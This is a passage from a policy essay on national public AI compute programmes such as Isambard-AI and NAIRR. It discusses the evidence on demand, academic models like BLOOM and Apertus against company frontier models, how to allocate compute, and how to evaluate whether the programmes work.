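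Many of the other projects that the University of Bristol describes apply AI to subjects such as dementia, heart disease, air pollution and the health of dairy cows. That fits the American pattern. Public compute seems to have brought many scientists into AI, which is different from bringing AI researchers back to large-scale training.

### Does high demand prove that compute was the constraint?

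Every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed, and McIntosh-Smith called the demand "pent up". On Canada's national research computing platform, demand for GPUs rose 25-fold from 2013, while supply met only about 20% of it.

High demand is to be expected when an expensive resource is free to use. Applicants who expect a cut may also ask for more than they need, which exaggerates the shortage. If every applicant in Canada had asked for twice what they could use, supply would have met 40% of the real need. That would still be a serious shortage, but requests alone can't show how serious it is, or whether the applicants wanted to train large models.

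The British evaluation found that AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period it covered, though there were already signs that this was changing. This seems to conflict with Bristol's oversubscribed calls, but both could be true if the calls offered only part of the machine's time or if successful applicants used less than their allocation. Early use was light. According to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*, almost 60 projects used about 100,000 GPU hours between January and early June 2025, before the full system opened, an average of less than 2,000 hours each.

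Forecasts of demand need even more caution. Salmon describes a government-commissioned study by the consultancy Technopolis, which estimates that the UK already needs 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year and that national programmes meet about 15% of this. But 15% of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, and Isambard-AI can supply at most

5,448 × 8,760 ≈ 48 million

or about a hundredth of that. At least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong.

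Some AI researchers also avoid shared machines they could use. SHAREing's *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources* describes a British project to find out why. The project plans to ask separately about training new models, adapting existing ones and only running them, which is sensible because these uses have very different requirements.

Waiting time is one likely reason, since a doctoral student might reasonably prefer four slow GPUs today to 100 fast ones next spring. Alam (2025), in slides on Isambard-AI, warns that other researchers can publish an idea first while its author waits for an allocation. Traditional supercomputing calls may open only once a year. The Bristol team wants researchers to have access within days or weeks of having an idea. In the American pilot, a decision can take three months, and getting started can take up to three more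 weeks.

### Large models built with public money

The clearest evidence that academics will do large-scale work if they can comes from the models they have built.

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, was an early example. More than 1,000 researchers took part in the project, which the company Hugging Face coordinated. They trained the model in 2022 on 384 GPUs of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, with a public compute grant worth about €3 million. BLOOM learned from about 366 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly

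6 × (176 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

Training BLOOM took slightly more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier. But a few months before BLOOM came out, Google had announced PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. That implies about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Apertus followed in 2025, trained on Switzerland's national supercomputer. Its larger version came out about a year and a half after Meta's Llama 3 70B, has the same number of parameters, and was trained on a similar amount of text.

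| Public model | Training compute | Company model | Training compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 3.9 × 10²³ | PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 79 |

Academics trained a model with 16 times the compute of BLOOM and still fell much further behind the frontier. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and Grok 4 was an unusually large run even for a company. Still, public compute has made large-scale work possible for a few teams if that means training a model with tens of billions of parameters, but not if it means matching the leading companies.

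Olmo 3 is harder to classify because Ai2, which built it, is a non-profit rather than a university. In 2025, NSF and Nvidia committed $152 million to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. NSF's share, $75 million, was more than twice the budget of the NAIRR operations centre.

Running machines and building models on this scale also takes people. Apertus relied on the supercomputing centre's engineers, and BLOOM relied on a company that could coordinate hundreds of volunteers. The Bristol centre has grown to about 35 staff in two years.

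### A few large projects or many small ones?

Isambard-AI's 48 million GPU hours a year would be enough for about 4,800 Gateway allocations, 48 of the largest AI for Science allocations or the training of eight models like Apertus. They would supply only a fifth of Grok 4's training run.

This arithmetic weakens one popular argument for concentration, that a country could catch up with the leading companies by spreading its compute less thinly. The Tony Blair Institute argues that the UK "cannot and should not try to compete" in training frontier models, because it lacks the money, land and energy. Planned expansion won't soon change this. The government wants to make AIRR 20 times as large by 2030, which over five years means growing about 1.8-fold a year. That is much faster than American universities have managed, but the world's AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year.

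A better argument for concentrating public compute on large projects is that it makes more difference there. Many academics can already do a project that needs five GPUs for three months, but almost none can train a 70-billion-parameter model. The results can also help people who never used the supercomputer. For example, a researcher with one server can use the published intermediate versions of Apertus to study how a model's abilities develop during training.

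But a large model can go out of date within a year or two, and nobody knows in advance which project deserves the money. A training run like the one for Apertus, on 4,096 GPUs, would occupy three quarters of Isambard-AI for three months, and hundreds of other groups would have to wait. Researchers outside AI would probably lose most. Technopolis found that references to AI in research had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% over five years, and concluded that future demand would be spread across many fields.

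Shared services could avoid part of this conflict. NSF supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Antypas describes as a way for scientists to examine and alter the internals of trillion-parameter models. One large installation can serve many small projects because each user needs the model only briefly. The Bristol centre is preparing a service that will run models for a wide range of users. However, neither service helps anyone who needs to train a model from scratch.

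A reasonable compromise would be to reserve perhaps a quarter of a national machine for one or two big open projects a year and leave the rest for smaller ones. On Isambard-AI, a quarter would be 12 million GPU hours, enough for two models like Apertus. No programme has yet tried to assess whether those models would be worth more than the roughly 1,200 Gateway projects they would displace.

### How to find out whether the programmes work

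Comparing successful applicants with everyone else would be misleading, because reviewers pick the strongest groups. A better method is to compare applicants who scored just above the cut-off with those who scored just below it:

Effect ≈ average outcome just above the cut-off − average outcome just below it

Two proposals that scored 7.1 and 6.9 are probably about equally good. If the cut-off was 7.0, only the first received the GPUs, so a later difference between the funded and unfunded proposals across many such pairs is likely due to the award.

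Suppose 18% of the groups just above the line later train a large model, compared with 10% of those just below. With 100 groups on each side, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 18 percentage points, so the award might have had no effect. With 1,000 on each side, it would run from 5 to 11. By April 2025, NAIRR had turned down or not yet approved only about 250 requests, and few of those can have been close to the line. A convincing study would have to combine data from several years or countries.

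A comparison of successful and rejected NAIRR applicants would also need to record how much compute each applicant used. Rejected applicants may get GPUs elsewhere, and NAIRR sometimes gives successful ones less than they asked for. Both would shrink the difference between the two groups and make compute seem less important than it is. The size of the award matters just as much. If researchers who receive 10,000 GPU hours don't take up large-scale training, that is no evidence against the argument that lack of compute keeps academics out of it, because 10,000 hours are too few to train a large model.

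The outcomes measured in a study of publicly funded compute should include the largest model each group trained from scratch, the topics of its papers before and after the award, and whether its members left for industry. User satisfaction and the number of projects don't show whether academics have returned to large-scale work. Groups may need a year to learn how to use a large machine and another to publish, so the study should follow them for at least three or four years.

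The cut-off method also misses people who never applied, including those who gave up on large models years ago. A funder could reach them by offering large allocations to randomly chosen AI groups that hadn't applied, and seeing how many accept.

NSF is well placed to start the simpler study. Antypas said that a full NAIRR would need long-term assessments, and the new operations centre must propose measures of success and will have a performance review after two years. The centre could begin by keeping every applicant's review score, including the scores of groups it turns down.
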